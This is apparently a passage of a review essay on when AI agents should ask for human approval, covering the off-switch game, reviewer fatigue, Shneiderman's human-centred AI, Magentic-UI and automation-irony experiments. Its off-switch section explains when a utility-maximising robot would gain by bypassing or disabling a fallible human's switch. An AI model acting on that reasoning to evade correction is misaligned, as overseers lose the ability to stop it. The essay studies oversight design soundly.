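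*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The second has a 17% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 10% chance if both fail. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working until the person replies.

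When one person answers questions from several agents, each answer delays the others, so no ranking that scores each agent separately gives the best order. In simulations, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The simulations assume the person always answers correctly.

### What an approval prompt is worth

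When an agent asks permission for something risky, the value of asking depends on whether the person would catch a harmful action. A simple model, offered here as an illustration, has four quantities. An action is harmful with probability *q* and would then cause a loss *L*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of harmful actions, and each prompt costs *c* in time and interruption. Ignoring harmless actions that she wrongly refuses, the net gain per prompt is:

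*qdL* − *c*

Suppose the shop's agent can run commands on the order database, and one command in a thousand would do $10,000 of damage. A clerk paid $30 an hour spends a minute on each prompt, so *c* is $0.50. Without review, the expected loss is 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per command. Prompting breaks even if the clerk catches 5% of the harmful commands. If she catches half, each prompt saves the shop a net $4.50 on average.

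The result is very different for small refunds. If the agent gets 1% of $60 refunds wrong and loses the full amount each time, the expected loss is 60 cents per refund. A 50-cent prompt to the clerk then saves money only if the clerk catches more than 83% of the errors.

Wrong refusals raise the bar. If the clerk refuses a share *f* of harmless actions, and each refusal costs *W* in lost work, the net gain becomes:

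*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fW* − *c*

For the database commands, if she refuses 2% of the harmless ones and each refusal costs $20, each prompt costs about 40 cents more and the break-even detection rate rises from 5% to 9%. If she refuses 5% and each refusal costs $50, the break-even rate rises to 30%.

A designer can use the same calculation to choose between reviewers. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman, sets out an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur. A clerk who catches more harmful commands than a filter could still be the worse choice if she also blocks far more harmless ones.

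### The off-switch game

In these calculations, the designer decides when the system defers to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that chooses for itself would have a reason to defer.

In their game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action worth *U* to her. It can act at once without consulting her, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

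Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the action being worth +10 to her and a 20% probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If she always chooses correctly, waiting has an expected value of 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

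Now suppose she chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, regardless of the kind of action. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is less than 4 if she is wrong more than a third of the time. In that case, a robot designed only to maximize her utility does better by bypassing her.

The paper makes the errors more realistic, so that she errs less when more is at stake, and describes the robot's belief about *U* by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is then:

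σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*

*R* measures how strongly her choice responds to the action's true value, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when her choices are more random. If the robot is certain, only the second term remains, and it has reason to wait only for someone who never makes a mistake. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

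A robot with no idea what its owner wants cannot pick useful actions, and the paper finds that artificially inflating its uncertainty makes it less valuable to her. The game is also limited to one decision, and her choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

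Newer versions resemble approval prompts more closely. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can override an action only if the agent asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information and attaches a penalty to both asking and overseeing. The agent then has no reason to ask a person who approves everything. In the robot example, waiting for such a person would be worth 4 minus the penalty, while acting at once is worth 4.

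If the shop's payment system rejects unapproved refunds, the agent can only ask or do nothing. In the robot example, asking is better than doing nothing until the person being asked is wrong two-thirds of the time.

### Where the numbers come from

All these results depend on figures that somebody has to supply, and the utilities are often guesses. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a filter that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. He counted letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a needless prompt, and by that measure the best policy was to send almost every action. At that ratio, a prompt is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%; at 10 to 1, the threshold rises to 10%. Turan acknowledges that he chose the ratio. Even *q* was open to dispute, since three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions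 were risky.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose each database command also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million loss. This adds $50 to the expected loss per command, five times as much as the original risk, and the break-even detection rate falls below 1%. At ten thousand commands a year, the shop would expect one such disaster a century, so it can't tell from its own records whether the true chance is one in a million or one in ten million, which would reduce the added loss from $50 to $5 per command.

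One response is to exclude some actions from the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorization can't be treated as just a penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that policy define the high-impact actions for each tool, so that the model doesn't guess from the wording of a request. This protects against a bad estimate of *p* or *q*, though whoever writes the policy still has to judge which actions are dangerous enough to include.

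The detection rate *d* also varies. It depends on *q*, because people miss more of what they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Making reviewers more alert can also produce more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, and the only one that worked had this effect. In the prompt model, *d* and *f* would rise together.

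Repetition seems to lower *d* as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. The study couldn't rule out that the code had improved. The software vendor Hyrax reports more direct evidence from an Anthropic test, in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 prompts. If *d* is 5%, the $0.50 prompt in the illustration only breaks even.

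Each prompt takes a minute of the reviewer's time and may also make her less careful with the next. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for 25 prompts and then gets steadily worse. Sending her 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her all of them let 57% through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue, so the simulation shows only that more prompts can mean less safety. A company could measure *d* for its own staff by mixing known-bad cases with the real ones, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. It should use only a few, because frequent test cases make harmful actions less rare and may make reviewers look better than they are.

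Even with accurate figures, the answer depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a bad command costs the shop only $500 and its customers the other $9,500. The shop's own expected loss is 50 cents per command, so a 50-cent prompt would break even only if the clerk caught every harmful command. If everyone's losses are counted, the prompt would break even if the clerk caught just 5% of them. The shop could therefore calculate correctly, drop the prompt and leave its customers worse off.

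A developer can face the opposite incentive, since it doesn't have to answer the prompts it adds. The developer also sets the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier would replace routine approval prompts in its coding agent on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic reported that users had been approving 97% of prompts, and that the new mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Users can choose a different default, but those who don't are relying on Anthropic's estimate of how much a mistake would harm them.

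## Human-centred AI and its critics

Human-centred AI is a design approach that seeks extensive automation while people keep effective control. It starts from the user, whereas a formula for when an agent should ask for input weighs the user's control against time and money. The approach's best-known advocate, Ben Shneiderman, was arguing in the 1990s about how much people should hand over to software.

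### The debate of 1997

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates that Shneiderman and Maes held that year at interface design conferences. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982. It lets people point at what they want to change, see the effect within about a tenth of a second, and undo it. His FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and users narrowed them to a few with sliders. A similar display showed how long 4,700 young offenders had waited for a treatment plan. Some odd lines looked like a bug until the researchers clicked on them and found groups arrested in drug raids on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. He also thought people would take responsibility for their actions if they understood the system and felt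 in control of it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else. She said that the Web was too disorderly to lay out on a screen, that most of its users had little training, and that an overloaded person has to delegate. Her group's Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods. The owner of a U2 album could tell one to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and hold firm on the price until near the end of a two-month sale. Maes granted that delegation gives up some control, but she didn't mind losing control of the details, and said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

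Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes said that an agent still needs a good direct-manipulation interface alongside it, and that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts itself, accepting that it could run out of sight, as it does in a car engine, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes thought they still disagreed partly because Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for people who used the Web a few hours a week.

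Responsibility was harder to settle. During the second debate, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers, at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took some of the blame for not explaining how the camera focused, and suggested that the photographer and the manufacturer might each accept a share. Shneiderman, the photographer and the manufacturer correspond roughly to the deployer, the user and the developer of an AI system.

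### Control and automation as two axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objected to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation and to the SAE driving levels because a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. He proposed separate axes for human control and computer automation. The table shows his examples for each quadrant and the four ways he described to give patients pain relief.

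| Quadrant | Examples | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Low control, low automation | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed amount |
| Low control, high automation | Airbags, pacemakers | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels |
| High control, low automation | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within limits on how often and how much |
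| High control, high automation | Lifts, digital cameras | The patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of pumps |

Shneiderman recommends combining high levels of human control and automation for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary. He doesn't want this combination in every product. For example, an airbag must deploy too quickly to involve the driver, and a pianist wants to play the piano herself.

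He sees dangers in both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the software, and the pilots weren't trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. To prevent these, he recommends interlocks, which block an action in dangerous conditions. For example, an aircraft's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Similarly, a shop's payment system could reject any refund larger than the price paid, whether the agent or the clerk entered it.

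Besides interface design, Shneiderman's proposal covers how AI systems are built and overseen. He wants engineering teams to keep audit trails, run benchmark tests and check their data for bias. He wants managers to invite reports of problems, review near misses as well as failures, and publish what went wrong. At the industry level, he relies on regulators, auditors, standards bodies and insurers. A summary of his work, also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), lists fifteen governance recommendations on the same three levels. These safeguards address accountability more directly than the chart's axes do. For example, an audit trail can show that the developer's prompt left out the price of the kettle, which a system's position on the chart would not reveal.

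### The camera, the lift and the pain pump

Shneiderman's lift and camera each give a person high control of one function and automate others. A passenger chooses the floor, while the machinery selects which car to send and controls when the doors may open. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment, while the camera sets the aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues could describe this without a second axis, because the passenger makes the choice and the lift carries it out.

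Autofocus is a better example for Shneiderman. A modern phone focuses by itself, but if it focuses on a bush, the user can tap the person behind it on the screen. The camera used at the 1997 debate also focused by itself, but its user didn't know where it was focusing. The two cameras have similar automation but give their users very different amounts of control, which is a good reason to keep automation and control on separate axes. Still, for any one photograph, either the user or the camera determines the point of focus, not both.

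Surgical robots support Shneiderman's claim that high automation can coexist with high human control better than pain pumps do. A robot that lets a surgeon make a more precise incision gives her more control over the incision. But this treats control as the ability to get the result one wants, which can differ from making the decision, as the pain pump shows. With a simple trigger, the patient determines the amount of medication within fixed limits. In Shneiderman's preferred design, software chooses the dose, so she has less say over the amount, although he rates both designs as high in human control. She may still be better off with the software, because she wants pain relief without an overdose.

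The two-axis claim therefore holds for whole products and for control over results. But for a single decision at a given moment, giving the machine more authority still leaves the person with less.

This ambiguity makes the chart hard to apply. Shneiderman lists anti-lock brakes among devices with high automation and low human control, but later cites them as an example of high levels of both. He says spell-checkers preserve user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review sympathetic to his framework, rates a word processor with a spell-checker as low in control. Shneiderman acknowledges the lack of objective measures and calls for research to develop them. Another sympathetic account, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), says the main point is context, such as when a task needs quick automated action and where human learning matters most. This makes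 the framework useful as a set of questions, but it gives designers no way to settle disagreements about how to rate a product.

Another objection is that the control axis covers only the person operating the system, not others it affects, such as the shop's customers. Shneiderman includes privacy, social justice and environmental protection among his broader goals, but neither axis measures them. He also offers no general way to resolve conflicts between people. Lifts have an override for firefighters because everyone accepts that fighting a fire matters more than a passenger's trip. There is no such agreement when the clerk wants to clear her queue and the customer wants her to read the whole complaint. A defender could answer that independent oversight exists to protect people other than the user. This identifies who might settle a conflict but not how, and Shneiderman says that practical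 guidelines for achieving fairness and responsibility are beyond the scope of his paper.

### From guidelines to buttons

In 2019, Microsoft published guidelines for human-AI interaction, written by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, including Horvitz. Shneiderman describes eighteen guidelines, covering initial use, normal use, problems and changes over time. A refund agent designed along these lines might tell the clerk at the start which complaints it handles badly, and show her the photograph it relied on for each refund. If it got a sum wrong, she could correct it without starting the case again. After an update, it would tell her what had changed. Under the guidelines, a system should also explain its actions and learn from the user's behaviour.

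Amershi also co-wrote *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Three of the prototype's features show what control can mean in practice.

In joint planning, the agent writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agent does not start until she accepts the plan. For example, if the agent plans to search Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, and she knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it, she can change that step before the agent wastes time on it. Planning takes some of her attention at the start, but the designers hope it will reduce corrections later.

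The agent's browser appears inside the interface, so the user can take over. While booking a shuttle, for example, she can interrupt, pick a different seat and hand the browser back. The agent can also ask her to do a step it can't manage, such as a CAPTCHA. It asks for help only after its own attempts have failed, because the designers wanted to interrupt people as little as possible. They settled on this rule through informal testing, and they say they have no reliable signal for when to interrupt. They could use Horvitz's thresholds to decide, but only if they could estimate how much each interruption burdens the user.

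For action approval, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent requests approval first. Scrolling never is, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button may be, so a second language model determines whether approval is needed. The "maybe" category is the hardest because one click can open a menu and another can send $600. Whether the user can approve the payment depends on how accurately the second model interprets the page.

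Magentic-UI treats the user as an extra agent on a team, to whom a coordinating agent can assign steps. Shneiderman rejects this way of thinking, saying that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners", a phrase aimed at Johnson and colleagues, who developed coactive design. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (2020), he asks designers to describe AI systems as powerful tools and appliances, partly to clarify who is responsible. The metaphor may matter less than he thinks, because Magentic-UI users can edit the plan, pause the work and take over the browser. This gives them much of the control he wants them to have, even though the code calls them agents.

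These controls don't guarantee that anyone will spot a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in later user tests that a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

Magentic-UI lets one person run several tasks at once. Mozannar and colleagues consider this one of the keys to making imperfect agents useful, and say the main limit is people's ability to oversee all the tasks. Even a single agent can work faster than a person can check. Suppose a coding agent changes 3,000 lines in ten minutes, and its reviewer can carefully read 500 lines an hour. She needs six hours to check the changes, and in that time the agent could change another 100,000 lines.

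*Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of high-speed trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, leaving traders with formal authority but no chance to use it. Shneiderman, who also discusses trading crashes, replies that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. Such repair works for trades that an exchange can cancel, but not for a message that customers have already read.

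Shneiderman's chart has a place for machines that act fast, such as airbags and pacemakers. He puts well-understood, predictable tasks there and demands extremely careful design and extensive testing. AI agents fit this category badly because people use them for open-ended tasks that developers can't fully test in advance. Agents act too quickly for a person to supervise each step, but they are too unpredictable to trust the way people trust airbags.

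Designers can still give people control of the parts that matter most. The user can approve the plan, set limits that the software enforces, and review irreversible steps before they run. Her control is then high at those points and low everywhere else. High control and high automation can coexist this way, but only if she knows enough about the work to set sensible limits and recognise a bad plan.

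### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that overseeing AI agents erodes people's ability to oversee them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 the irony that automation leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they have to step in, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents. A programmer who delegates most of her coding gets less practice at judging code. She also loses track of how the program works, so she has to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

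The erosion could also affect the agents. Approvals may become training data, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could come to favour confident summaries and simplified plans. These are harder to check and would make the reviewers even more passive. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and note that no developer would have to intend it.

Their evidence for a decline in skills is uneven. It includes studies of students who rely on chatbots, complaints from programmers, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent, and a programmer who feels distant from her code may be right about that and still find bugs as well as ever. The prediction that people get worse at oversight the longer they do it needs direct tests.

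Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both developers and deployers. They say developers should add friction at important moments. For example, the software could have a clerk record her own decision on a refund before showing her the AI agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence hers. At a risky step, the software could prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind. Developers can also save her attention by grouping related actions for review and automating checks that don't need judgement.

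Deployers would look after skills and working conditions. The shop could have its clerks handle some complaints without the agent, limit the length of their sessions, and stop rewarding them for the number of refunds they process. Nobody should approve work they stand to benefit from. If the shop tests its clerks with planted errors, it could give those who miss them a break or more training.

Many of these measures take time. If the clerk has to judge each case before seeing the agent's answer, the agent saves her little work, so requiring her to judge first makes more sense for a few expensive decisions than for every $60 refund. Planting errors and timing reviews also amount to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could use the results to rate its staff, and clerks who know the shop times their reviews might wait before clicking "approve". Early evidence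 suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but argue that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that a better interface won't help someone who has been reviewing for too long.

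The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences is not a reliable way to achieve it, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects user approval to produce trustworthy agents, but it is weaker where developers can check an agent's results without asking anyone's opinion, for instance by confirming that a refund matches the price paid.

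### How much autonomy is too much?

An earlier position paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), argues for a limit on autonomy. It ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

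"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It finds that some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, may grow with autonomy, but that many risks grow too. An agent with access to a bank account can easily make purchases, but it can also empty the account. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers determine what code the agent can use, so they can block some dangers in advance, for example by preventing it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that nobody foresaw. The paper therefore favours semi-autonomous systems, in which people always keep some control.

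It is not entirely clear which systems this rules out. The paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Magentic-UI does that automatically, but in an isolated environment that restricts what the code can reach, so it would be fully autonomous according to the table but not the definition. The definition fits the argument better, since the danger comes from code that can escape or override the limits people have set.

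According to the paper, supporters of full autonomy say that it could help scientists understand human intelligence and compensate for human error and irrationality. Some expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The paper argues that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. Whether the benefits would survive that restriction remains open, though the supporters' examples don't show that an agent needs unlimited freedom. For example, a system could help design a better crop without permission to rewrite its own safeguards.

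There are also more practical reasons to increase autonomy within limits. Maes's argument about overload is stronger now that one person may supervise several agents, and Shneiderman warns that too much human control can also be deadly. If oversight wears people down, that is another reason to ask them for fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument and recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement.

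The 2025 paper's main historical example shows that such a decision requires a second source of information and enough time to consult it. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a complaint has nothing to compare it with.

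## Laboratory experiments on operators of automated systems

A person who takes over from a failed machine has to notice the failure, work out what state the machine has left things in, and still know how to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines each of these abilities. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies, but automation also removes the daily work that would have kept the operator ready for them. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits, and drew largely on other researchers' studies. Later experimenters tested parts of her argument by making automated systems fail while people were working with them and measuring how well those people coped.

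### From less practice to a late takeover

When an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, she makes few adjustments and the output rises smoothly. A beginner overshoots the target, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills decay without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent her shifts watching an automatic controller may now perform like a beginner. If the readings swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her corrections. Something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual.

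The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. People retrieve facts more easily if they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have done so.

According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can detect abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. The automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, so that the operator doesn't notice it until it is beyond control.

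An operator who takes over at an alarm has little time to build up situation awareness. She must either act on very little information or spend the first few minutes finding out more. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge therefore suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have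 to step in.

Some of the studies she reviewed complicate the argument. In one, pilots using an autopilot planned less thoroughly when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more thoroughly when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot seems to have freed them to think about the emergency. Whether automation weakens someone's grasp of a situation may therefore depend on how they use the attention it saves.

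### Taking over from an expert system

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people take over when automation fails. Students did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The experiment compared several ways of sharing the decision between the student and the program. The program then failed, and the students had to navigate without it.

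Students with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness and performance after the failure tended to be worse when the program had done more of the work, although the students' reported workload didn't differ. Students did better with intermediate levels of automation, which left them some part in the decision, than with full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. A student who has to pick a route compares the options and remembers something about them, but one who watches a program pick it may take in very little.

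The result supports Bainbridge's argument about awareness but does not test her argument about the decay of skills, because a laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The evidence that less control reduced awareness is also firmer than the evidence that reduced awareness slowed decisions, because the experimenters could set how much control each student had but could only measure awareness. The slower decisions may have had another cause, such as students expecting the program to come back.

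### Complacency in a flight simulation

An operator can also fail to notice that the automation has made a mistake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

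The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with alternating reliability. The constant group included people with a poor routine as well as people with a good one, so predictability may make operators less vigilant even when the automation isn't especially good.

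When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Tired attention alone can't easily explain this, since the sessions lasted about as long as Bainbridge says people can watch effectively. A better explanation is that participants with other tasks shifted their attention away from the one the machine seemed to be handling. If so, giving operators fewer competing tasks would help more than shortening their shifts.

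The alternating condition can't be used directly as a design. Bainbridge had warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failure would make operators distrust the system. She also described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. A shop could keep its refund clerk alert by making the AI agent less reliable, but more bad refunds would go through and the clerk would end up redoing all the agent's work.

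A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments disagreed about how much automation was too much. Some found the best results at intermediate levels, while others found no drawback at any level. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis they published in 2014 to look for an overall pattern. They were testing Wickens's prediction that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

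The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the systems from least to most automated and the results from lowest to highest, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. It then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

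| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction. The benefit in routine running was the most consistent result. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, stayed the same in four and rose in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study, where people with more automation also reported a higher workload.

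These correlations show how consistently a result rose or fell, but not by how much. An experiment in which operators reacted one second late could produce the same correlation as one in which they lost control of the system. To judge whether a modest gain in routine operation justifies a worse result when something goes wrong, a designer would need the sizes of the effects, which many of the original papers didn't report.

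The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The clearest was the move from automation that gathers and analyses information to automation that also selects an action, which falls in the middle of the four-stage model. In six experiments that compared systems before and after this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. For example, a hospital system could flag abnormal symptoms and suggest a diagnosis, leaving the doctor to think through the treatment. If it also recommends a treatment, she may stop thinking it through and be less prepared to choose one herself if the system fails. The meta-analysis connects this to a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they generate it themselves.

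The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The figure of −0.90 comes from the only two of the six experiments that measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers also found the boundary by searching the results afterwards, which makes it more likely to be a chance pattern. The boundary would be a good hypothesis for a new experiment but is less secure as a rule for designers.

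The meta-analysis found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which weakens the advice to aim for the middle of the scale. It recommended instead that people stay somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in the experiment with pilots, made no difference in two of the others and worsened it in the third. Only the experiment with controllers tested performance after a breakdown, and the degree of automation had no effect there either. They accept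 that the model may predict how people behave in simple work, but doubt that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours apply to a control room.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies run in simulators that reproduce nuclear control rooms. In the most highly automated study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the operators helped when something failed. An expert on the process pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop, and the researchers also used recordings, interviews and measures of performance and awareness. They classified 17 cases as probably out of the loop and 127 as in the loop. After experts examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the experiment didn't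 vary the level of automation, so it couldn't show whether the crews would have done better with less automation.

A 1998 study raised a more basic problem. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the ratings by counting how often the plant's automatic devices acted and for how long, but found they could justify almost any classification. Ranking systems by degree of automation, as the meta-analysis did, is easier when an experimenter has built several versions of one device than when hundreds of controllers, interlocks and protective systems overlap.

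The other two studies varied how much of an operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, at a simulator run by the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted. The predicted drawback did not appear, as the procedures had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, participants worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. The 2018 presentation describes the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so the study is weak evidence about professionals.

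In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) describe an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. The crews worked without automated support and with three degrees of it. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction, though the result was only just statistically significant. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted. Operators did, as predicted, report more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the system did more.

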